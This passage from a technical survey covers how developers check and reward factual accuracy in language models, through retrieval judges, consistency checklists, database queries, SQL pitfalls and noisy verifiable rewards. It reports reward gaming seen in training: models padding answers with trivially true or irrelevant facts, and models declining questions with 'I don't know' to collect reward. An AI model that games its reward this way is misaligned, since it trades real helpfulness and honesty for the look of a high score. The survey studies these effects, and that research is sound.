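The researchers collected the evidence before training. They took prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models, searched Google using the answer in each conversation, and saved up to ten web pages per prompt. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and the judge, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. It doesn't split the answer into claims, so the method is two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward. If an answer makes a claim that wasn't in the original conversation and the saved pages don't cover it, the claim passes.

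An answer that makes no claims can't contradict anything, so it would also score 1. The main safeguard is a penalty that grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the original model. When the researchers set this penalty too low, the model began writing short, uninformative answers.

They compared Binary RAR with several other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims on two tests of long answers and the percentage of wrong answers on two tests of short ones. AlpacaEval uses general requests and measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies, so higher is better on that test.

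| Training | Biography | WildHallucination | PopQA | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore results | 66.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| Judge without evidence | 80.4 | 50.3 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

On Biography, Binary RAR cut the hallucination rate in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%. The average rate across Biography and WildHallucination fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which is the 39.3% reduction given in the paper's abstract.

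When a judge scored answers without evidence, training on its scores made long answers less accurate, which supports the case for grounding. In one of the researchers' examples, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1, because the score depended more on how much the answer covered.

Training with the VeriScore reward cut unsupported claims in long answers almost as much as training with Binary RAR did, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. The model had learned to write trivially true general statements and to add correct but irrelevant facts. As the researchers describe it, this VeriScore reward has no relevance term, so it is closer to the reward in Meta's precision-only run, which also made answers less helpful, than to the one Meta recommends. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Binary RAR beats Meta's full method.

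Binary RAR also shortened the model's biographies, from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The reward is all-or-nothing, so every doubtful claim puts the whole answer at risk. If each claim is right with probability 0.9 and the judge catches every error, an answer with 10 claims passes 35% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 4% of the time.

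On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know", since that earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. It declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions and 27.5% of the GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that it gave about two fewer correct answers per hundred questions on PopQA and about five fewer per hundred on GPQA. When the researchers told it to guess, it did as well as before, so the training had not removed the knowledge. KnowRL's wrong answers had also fallen because of refusals.

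Scores on general tests of reasoning, programming and instruction following stayed about the same on average. The researchers had a rule to stop training if any of these scores dropped by more than 10%, so that rule, as well as the reward, may have kept the side effects small.

### What silence costs under each rule

VeriScore and Binary RAR have opposite silence rules. A claim on which the search finds nothing fails under VeriScore and passes under Binary RAR.

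Suppose the evaluator has a 0.7 chance of finding the evidence that settles each claim, independently of the other claims, and the judge never misreads that evidence. An answer with ten true claims will then have seven supported on average. Its average score is 0.70 if the reward is the share of claims supported, but it always gets full marks if only contradictions lower the reward.

If two of the true claims are replaced with false ones, the average share supported falls to 0.56, because only the eight true claims can count toward it. Under the contradiction rule, the evaluator misses each false claim with probability 0.3, so it misses both with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Otherwise the answer gets 0. The table repeats the calculation for an obscure subject, where the evaluator finds the evidence only a fifth of the time.

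| Answer | Chance of finding evidence | Average score, support required | Average score, only contradictions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 true claims | 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 true, 2 false | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 10 true claims | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 8 true, 2 false | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

With good evidence, the contradiction rule separates the two answers much more clearly than the support rule does. If the evaluator searches afresh for each answer, luck in the search makes the support rule score the answer with two false claims higher 16% of the time, and training would then reinforce the worse answer. The two answers tie another 16% of the time. Under the contradiction rule, the worse answer never scores higher, and it ties 9% of the time.

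Both rules fail when the evidence is poor. The support rule gives the true answer about obscure matters a score of only 0.20, so a model trained on it should learn to prefer well-documented facts. The contradiction rule accepts the false answer 64% of the time, so it does little to stop a model from inventing details that no web page discusses.

The example also makes the contradiction rule look better than it would in real searches. It assumes that a false claim is as easy to refute as a true one is to support, which is unlikely for an invented detail about an obscure subject. It also treats claims about one subject as independent, which they aren't really. If the same missing page would have refuted both false claims, the probability that neither is refuted is 0.3 instead of 0.09.

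Chen and colleagues conclude that Binary RAR works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. The silence rule alone doesn't explain its results. When the researchers tried a graded reward based on the share of claims without a contradiction, the model again drifted towards correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Turning VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 also made answers less helpful.

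### Moving the search out of training

Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) went further in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, removing retrieval from the training loop by checking claims in advance. The original model answers each question eight times, and a second model extracts the claims. A judge then compares the claims with a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025.

After removing duplicates and unimportant facts, the researchers turn the supported claims into a checklist for each question, averaging about 11 items. They also use the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness model to score a claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up. They leave out claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes.

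During training, a small judge labels every checklist item as stated correctly in the answer (*C* items), contradicted (*X*) or missing (*M*). With the weights that worked best, the main part of the reward is:

$$R = \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{C}{C+X+M} + \frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{C}{C+X} + \frac{1}{2} \cdot (\text{average truthfulness score})$$

Suppose an answer covers 6 of 11 items correctly, contradicts 1 and omits 4, and its claims have an average truthfulness score of 0.90. The three terms are 0.14, 0.21 and 0.45, for a total of 0.80. Smaller terms score general quality, length and format.

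Cost is the clearest argument for this design. Li and colleagues compared the time per training step with that of a reward based on FActScore:

| | FActScore reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, once | None | About 20 hours |
| Writing the answers | 35 s | 35 s |
| Calculating the reward | 1,056 s | 127 s |
| Everything else | 50 s | 50 s |
| Whole step | 1,141 s | 212 s |

The reward calculation is about 8 times faster and the whole step is 5.4 times faster. The paper also gives 5.4 as the speedup for the reward calculation, but its timings don't support that. The time saved makes up for the preparation after about 78 steps. A run of 100 steps takes 5.9 hours instead of 31.7. The first run therefore saves about 6 hours once the preparation is included, and each later run with the same materials saves nearly 26.

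In a separate test on 50 answers, VeriScore made about 33 searches per answer and fed its language model some 334,000 tokens (word fragments). The consistency reward made no searches and used about 1,450 tokens. Training on it also can't be stalled by a search company's request limits or slow responses. Binary RAR avoids live search too, by saving web pages in advance, but it still shows the judge some evidence.

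Li and colleagues also believe that reinforcement learning mostly brings out knowledge a model already has, so they reward the model for stating more of that knowledge and for not going beyond it. FENCE deletes unfamiliar facts for a similar reason.

The results partly support them. Training with the consistency reward raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's FActScore from 46.8% to 61.2%, while using FActScore itself as the reward raised it to 54.8%. When the researchers started from a model that had already learned to reason before answering, the FActScore reward gave a higher FActScore than the consistency reward, 57.6% against 55.7%. But it lowered recall on a test of Wikipedia-based questions from 0.503 to 0.472, while the consistency reward raised recall to 0.663.

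Neither half of the reward works well by itself. Trained without the checklist, the first Qwen model reached a FActScore of 69.6%, but on one set of questions GPT-4.1 chose its answers over the original model's only 36.8% of the time. Training with both halves raised that rate to 94.6%.

The truthfulness model is fast, but it scores claims from memory, so it provides no evidence that someone can inspect. Its 14-billion-parameter version was right on only 83.5% of a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. Its scores also don't reflect changes in facts after the Wikipedia copy was made. The FActScore test used the same Wikipedia copy and the same judge as the preparation, so it would miss errors in either. Li and colleagues say that the materials will work for models of other sizes, but they built separate materials for each of the three sizes they tested.

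They acknowledge that tying a model to its original knowledge may reinforce its mistakes, and that the method can't teach it new facts. They describe this as a trade-off between honesty and correctness. The Wikipedia check should remove some of these mistakes, but only those that Wikipedia contradicts.

### Marking doubtful steps

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, also moves the checking out of the training loop, but teaches the model to judge its own reasoning. The model explores a question as usual and marks each step as reliable or unreliable. It then writes an answer that leaves out or softens what came from the unreliable steps.

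To create training examples, the researchers ran VeriScore on the reasoning behind existing answers. They labeled a step reliable if at least a set share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then rewrote each answer to fit these labels, without adding new information. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%. Models trained on the examples produce the labels themselves and don't need to search when they answer. For the smaller models, a second stage uses a larger trained model as a teacher.

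The researchers used both earlier rewards as baselines. The table shows average VeriScore results on five sets of questions. Higher scores are better, unlike with hallucination rates. The score combines precision and recall, so a model can lose points if it cuts correct facts along with false ones.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.60 | 65.63 | 67.49 | 61.51 |
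| VeriScore reward | 59.93 | 65.16 | 69.15 | 67.95 |
| Binary RAR | 59.73 | 65.76 | 68.48 | 68.10 |
| Marked reasoning | 63.23 | 69.11 | 73.05 | 71.79 |
| Marked reasoning and teacher | 66.10 | 70.63 | – | – |

Marked reasoning scores highest for every model, and the two rewards hardly help the smaller Qwen models. This is surprising for Binary RAR because, in its developers' own test, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its correct claims about people on average and dropped most of the wrong ones. If a good biography should have 20 supported claims, that would raise the combined score from about 0.35 to 0.51. In this table, the same model's biography score rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. The prompts and the checker differed, and the rerun may not have reproduced the original training well. The table is therefore stronger evidence for marked reasoning than against Binary RAR.

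The labels affect what the model writes. Its answers became longer when the researchers changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable", and shorter when they did the reverse. The method also reduced the time to write an answer by 21% to 37%, mainly because the final answers were less than half as long.

Giving the model documents when it answers helps far more than any of this training. Qwen3-8B's biography score rose from 39.90 to 84.40 when it could read retrieved text, while marked reasoning alone raised it to 49.73. With both, it reached 86.45. Some of the jump may come from the model and the evaluator reading similar pages, in which case the evaluator would miss errors that the model repeated from those pages.

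## Database records, from 2024

FActScore, VeriScore and Binary RAR all compare claims with published text, so none of them could check the refund date that the shop chatbot gave for order 4411. That date is unpublished, but the shop's payment software recorded it in a row of the shop's database when the refund went out.

A database row gives an exact value for a named thing. If a refund's row has 2026-03-03 in a date column, a program can compare that with the claimed date without a language model. A help page might say only that refunds "usually arrive within a week", and a judge would have to decide whether a claimed date of 3 March fits. A database also has a schema, which lists its tables, their columns and the type of value in each column, so the evaluator can find out in advance what it can look up. If no column stores the courier's name, the evaluator can stop looking, whereas a web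 search might always turn up one more page.

Databases can also supply totals that don't appear in any document. If the chatbot claims that the shop refunded 212 orders in March, a query can count that month's refunded orders.

### Tables small enough to read

TabFact, a dataset from 2019, pairs each claim with a single Wikipedia table. Checking a claim often means comparing values or calculating a sum, average or maximum. Theologitis and Suciu explain in *Thucy* (2026) that a claim counts as false if any part of it conflicts with the table.

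These tables fit into a language model's prompt, so the model can read every row before it judges a claim. A shop's full order history is too long for that, and a model may also make counting mistakes when it reads a long table. Later evaluators therefore write queries and use the database to do the counting.

### Grading an agent by the final database

By 2024, language models could also change databases. τ-bench, released that year, tests agents (models that act through software tools) on customer service for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model and calls tools to look up, change or cancel orders and bookings. It must follow a written policy. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 165 tasks.

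*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) calls the grading method final-state evaluation. Each task has a reference sequence of tool calls, and running them produces the goal state of the database. An agent passes if its conversation leaves the database in an equivalent state, whatever route it took. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of 45 euros on order 4411, and only the database counts:

| What the agent does | Goal state | Grade |
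|---|---|---|
| Refunds 45 euros to the customer's card | 45 euros to the card | Pass |
| Does the same, but tells the customer a wrong date | 45 euros to the card | Pass |
| Refunds 45 euros as a gift voucher | 45 euros to the card | Fail |
| Does nothing, when policy forbids the refund | No refund | Pass |

The comparison needs no judge, and a persuasive reply can't change the result. But it doesn't check what the agent told the customer, and an agent that correctly refused gets the same result as one that did nothing because it misunderstood the request.

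The goal states have turned out to be unreliable. Princeton HAL runs a public leaderboard for agents, and its *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in their grading or description. Princeton HAL also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks. Some of the excluded tasks had wrong passenger details in the goal state, and others involved dates in the past, which made the requested action impossible. In some, the goal state required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy prohibited it from canceling, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

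*SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and missing details in the shop tasks. For example, a customer says "pay with the credit card" but has several cards on file. An agent that picks a reasonable card can still fail because the goal state lists a different one. The researchers released a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified. The benchmark's maintainers published their own corrected tasks in March 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* page.

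Rerunning the reference calls is a weak test of a goal state, because the same calls produced it. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors that the generated reference and the replay share. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark with a similar design, suggests how much a replay can miss. Its developers checked their generated tasks by replay and also reviewed all 580 by hand, and the manual review found 101 that needed correction.

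Language models can also look for faulty tasks. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the transcript of a failed run along with the policy and the answer key. They first check whether the agent broke a written rule, and attribute the failure to the task only if it didn't. They skip runs that passed, so they can't find a wrong goal state that caused an incorrect run to pass.

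A benchmark with a correct goal state can still give a wrong grade if it also checks the agent's words. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost in total. The agent made all the right changes and correctly added 402 and 306 dollars to get 708. The agent failed because the grading program required the text "1628" in the answer.

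### A check by query

An evaluator can compare a database's final state with a goal state if someone has prepared one. To check a sentence in an ordinary reply, the evaluator has to write its own query, usually in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

Take the claim "the shop refunded order 4411 on 3 March". The evaluator reads the schema and finds a table called `refunds`. It then maps the words of the claim to columns. "Order 4411" corresponds to `order_id`. "Refunded" could mean that the customer requested a refund, that a clerk approved it or that the money went out, and the table has a `status` column that distinguishes these. "On 3 March" should correspond to `paid_on`, not `requested_on`. The query is:

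```sql
SELECT paid_on, status, amount
FROM refunds
WHERE order_id = 4411;
```

It returns one row with the values 2026-03-03, "paid" and 45.00. The date and status match the claim, so the verdict is "supported".

Fetching the date before comparing it lets the evaluator refute the claim when the row has 5 March and abstain when there is no row. A shorter check would add `AND paid_on = '2026-03-03'` to the query and accept the claim if any row came back, but an empty result could then mean that the shop paid on another day, that it never paid, or that the order number is wrong.

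Claims about many rows need different calculations. In *EVERGREEN* (2026), Lee, Yeom and colleagues classify the claims they saw in summaries of large tables at the data company Snowflake. The table below applies their main types to the shop.

| Claim | What the query must find |
|---|---|
| Some customers returned the thermometer | At least one matching row |
| The shop paid every March refund within five days | No refund that took longer |
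| At least 20 customers returned the thermometer | A count of 20 or more |
| Most returns were for damaged goods | A share above one half |
| The thermometer is the most returned product | Its rank after counting returns for each product |

Confirming the claim about March requires checking every refund it covers, because a single slow one would refute it. A search that retrieves only the ten most relevant rows therefore can't confirm it, however well it ranks them.

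Some columns contain free text, such as customer reviews. Evergreen has a language model label each review, for example by whether it complains about the service, and the database then counts the labels. Evergreen stops as soon as the remaining rows can't change the verdict. On 32 test claims, it reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.83 for the best competing method. The test is small, but it supports having the model label one row at a time and the database do the arithmetic.

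### From one table to many databases

Theologitis and Suciu built Thucy to check claims against databases it hasn't seen before. A language model called the verifier plans the check and gives the verdict, with help from three other models. One surveys the available databases, another looks up tables and columns, and a third writes and runs the SQL. Thucy's report includes the queries, so anyone who knows SQL can rerun them.

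In one example, Seattle's city attorney wrote that property crime and violent crime both fell in 2024. Thucy queried roughly 1.5 million police records and grouped the crimes by year and category. Property crimes rose from 40,951 to 41,220 and violent crimes from 5,435 to 5,477, so Thucy rejected the claim.

On a test set of about 2,000 TabFact claims, Thucy was right 94.3% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the best earlier system. Its accuracy was still 93.7% when GPT-4o-mini powered the three helpers. But the verifier used GPT-5 in both runs, while the earlier system used GPT-4-turbo, so the newer model may explain much of the gain. Each TabFact claim comes with a single table, so the test doesn't measure how well Thucy chooses among databases, its main purpose. A check cost about 5 cents on TabFact and 20 cents on the messier Seattle claims.

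*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test based on BIRD, a collection of questions about real databases with human-written reference SQL queries. The researchers kept questions whose queries combine many rows or several tables, and ran the queries to get the answers. GPT-5 then wrote claims that agreed with an answer, contradicted it or went beyond the data. Screening by three models from other companies removed about 14% of the claims.

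ClaimDB has 53,368 claims about 80 databases. The database for a claim has 11.3 tables and 4.6 million records on average. A database of that size would take about 110 million tokens as text, far more than a model can read at once.

The researchers gave 30 models a tool for running SQL and tested them on about 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three verdicts. Seventeen scored below 55%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-5-mini scored highest, with 82.7%, but only 36.7% without the tool. All 30 were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

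### Claims that the database cannot settle

The correct verdict for a third of the test claims is "not enough information". Some of these claims concern things the database doesn't store. For example, one claim says most families in a Californian town teach their children at home, but the database covers only schools. Others are matters of opinion, or describe what would have happened if a new school had opened. The table shows how often five of the models gave the correct verdict.

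| Model | True claims | False claims | Unsettled claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% | 82.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% | 80.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7% | 65.6% | 10.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6% | 31.1% | 94.0% | 52.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a definite verdict on nearly a third of the claims that the data couldn't settle. Qwen3-8B recognised nearly all of these claims, but only because it answered "not enough information" so often, including for more than half of the claims that a query could have settled.

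The best models also rejected many true claims. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never abstained when the data could confirm or refute a claim, so nearly all their mistakes on true claims must have been rejections. That means GPT-5-mini rejected about 25% of true claims and accepted about 5% of false ones. If developers used it to reward another model, it would penalise true statements much more often than it rewarded false ones.

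Most wrong verdicts must have come from queries that ran but were unsuitable, or from results that the model misread. Broken SQL wasn't the main cause, because GPT-5-mini's queries ran successfully 93% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 99%, and the failed queries were spread evenly over right and wrong verdicts.

ClaimDB's claims that the database can't settle are easier to recognize than some that a shop would encounter, because the schema or the claim's wording always shows that no query can help. A refund claim, by contrast, fits the `refunds` table, so if the row is missing, the evaluator can't tell from the schema that the shop may have paid anyway.

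### When the table lags behind the event

Suppose the shop's payment software issues the refund at 10:00 on 3 March. The evaluator queries a reporting table instead of the payment software, because heavy queries to that software could slow down payments. A program updates the table every night at 02:00.

| Time | Event | What the query finds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:00 | The shop pays the refund | No row |
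| 3 March, 15:00 | The chatbot says that the shop paid today, and the evaluator checks | No row |
| 4 March, 02:00 | The nightly load copies the refund | Paid on 3 March |
| 4 March, 09:00 | The evaluator repeats the check | Paid on 3 March |

If the evaluator treats a missing row as proof that a claim is false, it rejects a true claim in the afternoon and accepts the same claim the next morning, after the table has been updated. A stale table can also lead the evaluator to accept a false claim. If the customer's bank returns the payment at noon on 4 March, the table shows the status "paid" until the next nightly update, and the evaluator will accept a claim that the customer has the money.

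How far a table lags behind the main database depends on the kind of copy. A replica receives changes continuously and is often seconds behind, though the delay can grow when the system is busy. A reporting table may be up to a day behind. A snapshot is not updated after it is taken, so it is a poor source for today's refunds.

The evaluator can guard against this by looking up when the last complete load finished. If the claim is about a later event, a missing row means "not enough information". The date of the newest refund in the table is a worse guide, because the shop may have paid no refunds for two days.

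Correcting a record can cause a related problem. Suppose the shop paid on 3 March, but a clerk entered 2 March and corrected it on 6 March. On 4 March the chatbot looked up the order and told the customer "2 March", which matched the record but was wrong. An evaluator checking that reply against the database would accept it on 5 March but reject it on 7 March.

The database needs two kinds of date to separate the two cases. Valid time is when something was true in the world, here 3 March for the payment. Transaction time is when the database recorded it, here 6 March for the corrected entry. If the shop keeps old versions with both dates, an evaluator can check the reply against what is now known, or against what the chatbot could have known on 4 March. The first check shows whether the reply is true, and the second shows whether the chatbot used its source properly. If the correction overwrote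 the old row, only the first check is possible.

The Seattle crime records list offence dates and report dates in separate columns. Thucy checked the city attorney's claim by offence date, so a burglary committed in December 2024 but reported in February 2025 would count towards 2024, though nobody could have counted it in January. Thucy found rises of only 269 property crimes and 42 violent crimes. Late reports could account for increases that small, so the claim may have been correct when the attorney wrote it.

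ClaimDB checks every claim against a fixed copy of a database, so it can't measure how often stale data causes wrong verdicts. Theologitis and colleagues warn that newer data could lead to different answers.

### Queries that run but mislead

Even an up-to-date table gives a wrong answer to a badly written query. SQL has a special value, NULL, for an empty entry, and comparing anything with NULL gives neither true nor false but "unknown". A filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. Suppose the shop has ten refunds, four with the reason "damaged", three with "late" and three with no reason recorded. This query should count the refunds for other reasons than damage:

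```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM refunds
WHERE reason <> 'damaged';
```

The query returns 3, because the filter drops the three rows with no reason recorded. The real number could be anywhere from 3 to 6. If the chatbot says that at least five refunds had nothing to do with damage, the evaluator should abstain, but the result of 3 looks like a clear refutation.

Something similar probably affected Thucy when it checked a news report that violent crime in downtown Seattle had fallen by 36% in the summer of 2025. Thucy selected downtown crimes by neighbourhood, found no such fall and rejected the claim. About half the entries in the neighbourhood column were empty. The researchers then traced the figure to an article about the police's "M" sector, which covers the downtown core. When they submitted the article's wording, Thucy used the sector column, counted 67 violent crimes compared with 105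 a year earlier, and accepted the claim. The second check changed both the column and the boundaries of "downtown", so it doesn't show how much the empty entries mattered. Boundaries alone can reverse the trend, since violent crimes rose from 30 to 37 within 0.5 km of the central library but fell from 112 to 87 within 0.7 km.

Joins cause another common mistake. A join combines rows from two tables that share a value, such as an order number. Suppose order 4411 contained three items and the shop made one refund of 45 euros. An evaluator that wants to know what the customer bought might write:

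```sql
SELECT SUM(r.amount)
FROM refunds r
JOIN order_items i ON i.order_id = r.order_id
WHERE r.order_id = 4411;
```

The join pairs the refund with each of the three items, so the query counts the 45 euros three times and returns 135. The evaluator would then reject the correct amount. `SUM(DISTINCT r.amount)` returns 45 here, but it would also count two separate refunds of 20 euros as one. It is safer to add up the refunds before joining the tables.

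People who write SQL professionally make these mistakes too. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined the reference queries in BIRD and the newer Spider 2.0-Snow. Both collections test text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a query. In four Spider examples, a join or similar operation duplicated rows.

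The most common errors, found in about 58% of the faulty examples in each collection, came from misunderstanding the data or the schema. Queries meant to find who wrote a forum post used the table of people who had edited it. In a database of Californian schools, the annotators had labelled a column as useless, although it separated schools from school districts. A racing database stored lap times as text, so sorting them alphabetically would put a lap of 11 minutes before one of 2 minutes. The existing data didn't expose this error, so the wrong query returned the right driver until the researchers added a very slow lap.

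Four Spider queries mistakenly ended their date ranges at the start of the last day, so they left out everything that happened after midnight that day. A count of the shop's March refunds with the same mistake would leave out any refund made after 00:00 on 31 March.

Other queries are valid but compute something nobody asked for. One Spider question concerns the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, which is in the Persian Gulf. The database function expects longitude first, but the annotators put latitude first, so the query searches near a point in north-western Ukraine. An evaluator could make a similar mistake with the shop's data by fetching the customer's latest refund instead of the refund for order 4411. The query would run and return a real date, and the evaluator would reject a true claim because of it.

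### How often the reference queries are wrong

Researchers have checked three samples to estimate how common such errors are. Jin and Zhu checked BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and the Spider examples with published reference queries. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of BIRD's training questions and reported the 62% figure that Gupta and Joshi's survey cites.

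| Sample | Examples checked | Examples with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 263 | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 76 | 62.8% |
| BIRD training set | 600 | 372 | 62.0% |

The audits of BIRD Mini-Dev and Spider count ambiguous questions and incorrect background notes as well as wrong queries, so these figures don't mean that more than half the queries return a wrong result. When Jin and Zhu corrected a separate sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 needed some change and 41 needed a different query. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a stricter count, in which reviewers left flawed questions as they were and corrected only the queries. They changed 16.1% of the queries in BIRD Mini-Dev.

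The two studies in the table also share researchers. The company Arcwise had earlier audited BIRD Mini-Dev and found errors in 32.3% of the examples. Jin and Zhu used an AI agent to flag suspicious examples, and people then reviewed those and looked for similar cases. That probably explains why they found more errors than Arcwise did. Errors that the agent didn't flag may remain.

Faulty reference queries can change which system looks best. Jin and Zhu ran 16 text-to-SQL systems on their 100 BIRD questions before and after the corrections. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's grade from wrong to right. In five of these, the annotators had forgotten to remove duplicates before counting. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake on two of those five questions and had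 been marked correct.

BIRD's errors also carry over to ClaimDB. Theologitis and colleagues took their test claims from BIRD's development set because other researchers had already cleaned it up, but BIRD Mini-Dev comes from the same set. Reviewers checked 150 ClaimDB claims by hand and found no wrong verdicts. But they were told to compare each claim with the stored question and answer, so they would probably have missed an answer that came from a faulty query. One of ClaimDB's published examples contains a mix-up that Jin and Zhu found in BIRD. The question asks about pupils in grades 1 through 12, while the claims based on its answer refer to "K-12" enrolment, which includes kindergarten.

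## Training on a reference that is sometimes wrong, 2025 to 2026

Developers also use answer keys, test suites and reference queries to set training rewards, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For some time, researchers treated the programs that check the answers as nearly exact. Gupta and Joshi cite a project that called exact matching "unhackable" and a survey that argued a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker.

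Audits then found that answer checkers reject many correct answers and that test suites accept many wrong programs. Some researchers concluded that an imperfect checker is good enough for training, while others concluded that its errors are destructive. Both conclusions can be right because the researchers studied different kinds of error.

### How much signal survives random errors

The simplest theory assumes that a checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *p* and rejects a correct one with probability *n*. A correct answer then earns 1 − *n* on average, and a wrong one earns *p*. The training algorithm compares answers to the same question with one another, so only the difference matters:

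$$J = (1 - n) - p = 1 - p - n$$

Suppose *p* is 0.2 and *n* is 0.3. Correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so *J* is 0.5. If half of the model's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.45. Correct answers then earn 0.25 more than the average, and wrong ones 0.25 less. With an exact checker, both differences would be 0.5. Each training step therefore changes the model about half as much, and training takes roughly twice as many steps.

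If *J* is zero, correct and wrong answers get the same average reward, so training favors neither. If *J* is negative, wrong answers get a higher average reward, so training makes the model worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the course of training with an equation for *b*, the share of wrong answers to a question:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma} \, b^2 (1-b)^2$$

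Here η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common. Nothing changes if *b* is exactly 1, because the model then produces no correct answers to reinforce. For any positive *J*, the theory predicts that the model will eventually become as accurate as it would with an exact checker.

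The researchers tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the test suite's pass/fail results. Each row below averages five runs of 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
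| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The sign of *J* had the predicted effect, but the runs were too short to show whether the models with a positive *J* would have caught up with the model trained without errors.

Developers who know a checker's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a method that subtracts *p* (the share of wrong answers accepted) from each reward and divides the result by *J* (1 − *p* − *n*, where *n* is the share of correct answers rejected). With *p* at 0.1 and *n* at 0.2, an accepted answer scores 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one scores −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with an exact checker. Averaged over six maths tests,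 models trained this way scored close to those trained with error-free rewards. Dividing by *J* also magnifies random variation, so the corrected rewards become less stable as *J* shrinks.

### Where the formula fails

In the table's two rows with a *J* of 0.3, the model gained 3.2 points over its untrained version with only false negatives and 1.8 points with only false positives.

The σ in the full equation may explain part of this. Training divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, which is small when the checker rejects nearly everything. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, *J*/σ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives, so the model trained with only false negatives should improve more than twice as fast at the start. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the model wrote only eight answers per problem and learns nothing from a set with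 no accepted answers.

Late in training, the same theory instead favours a checker with no false negatives. The share of wrong answers should shrink in proportion to 1/*t*² with such a checker, but only 1/*t* if there are some false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite this as support for their result, although it supports the opposite conclusion.

Other experiments show little about which error is worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests 25 combinations of error rates, but its design treats the two errors as interchangeable, so it can't separate their effects.

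Tolerance of wrong rewards also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.02% on a maths test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

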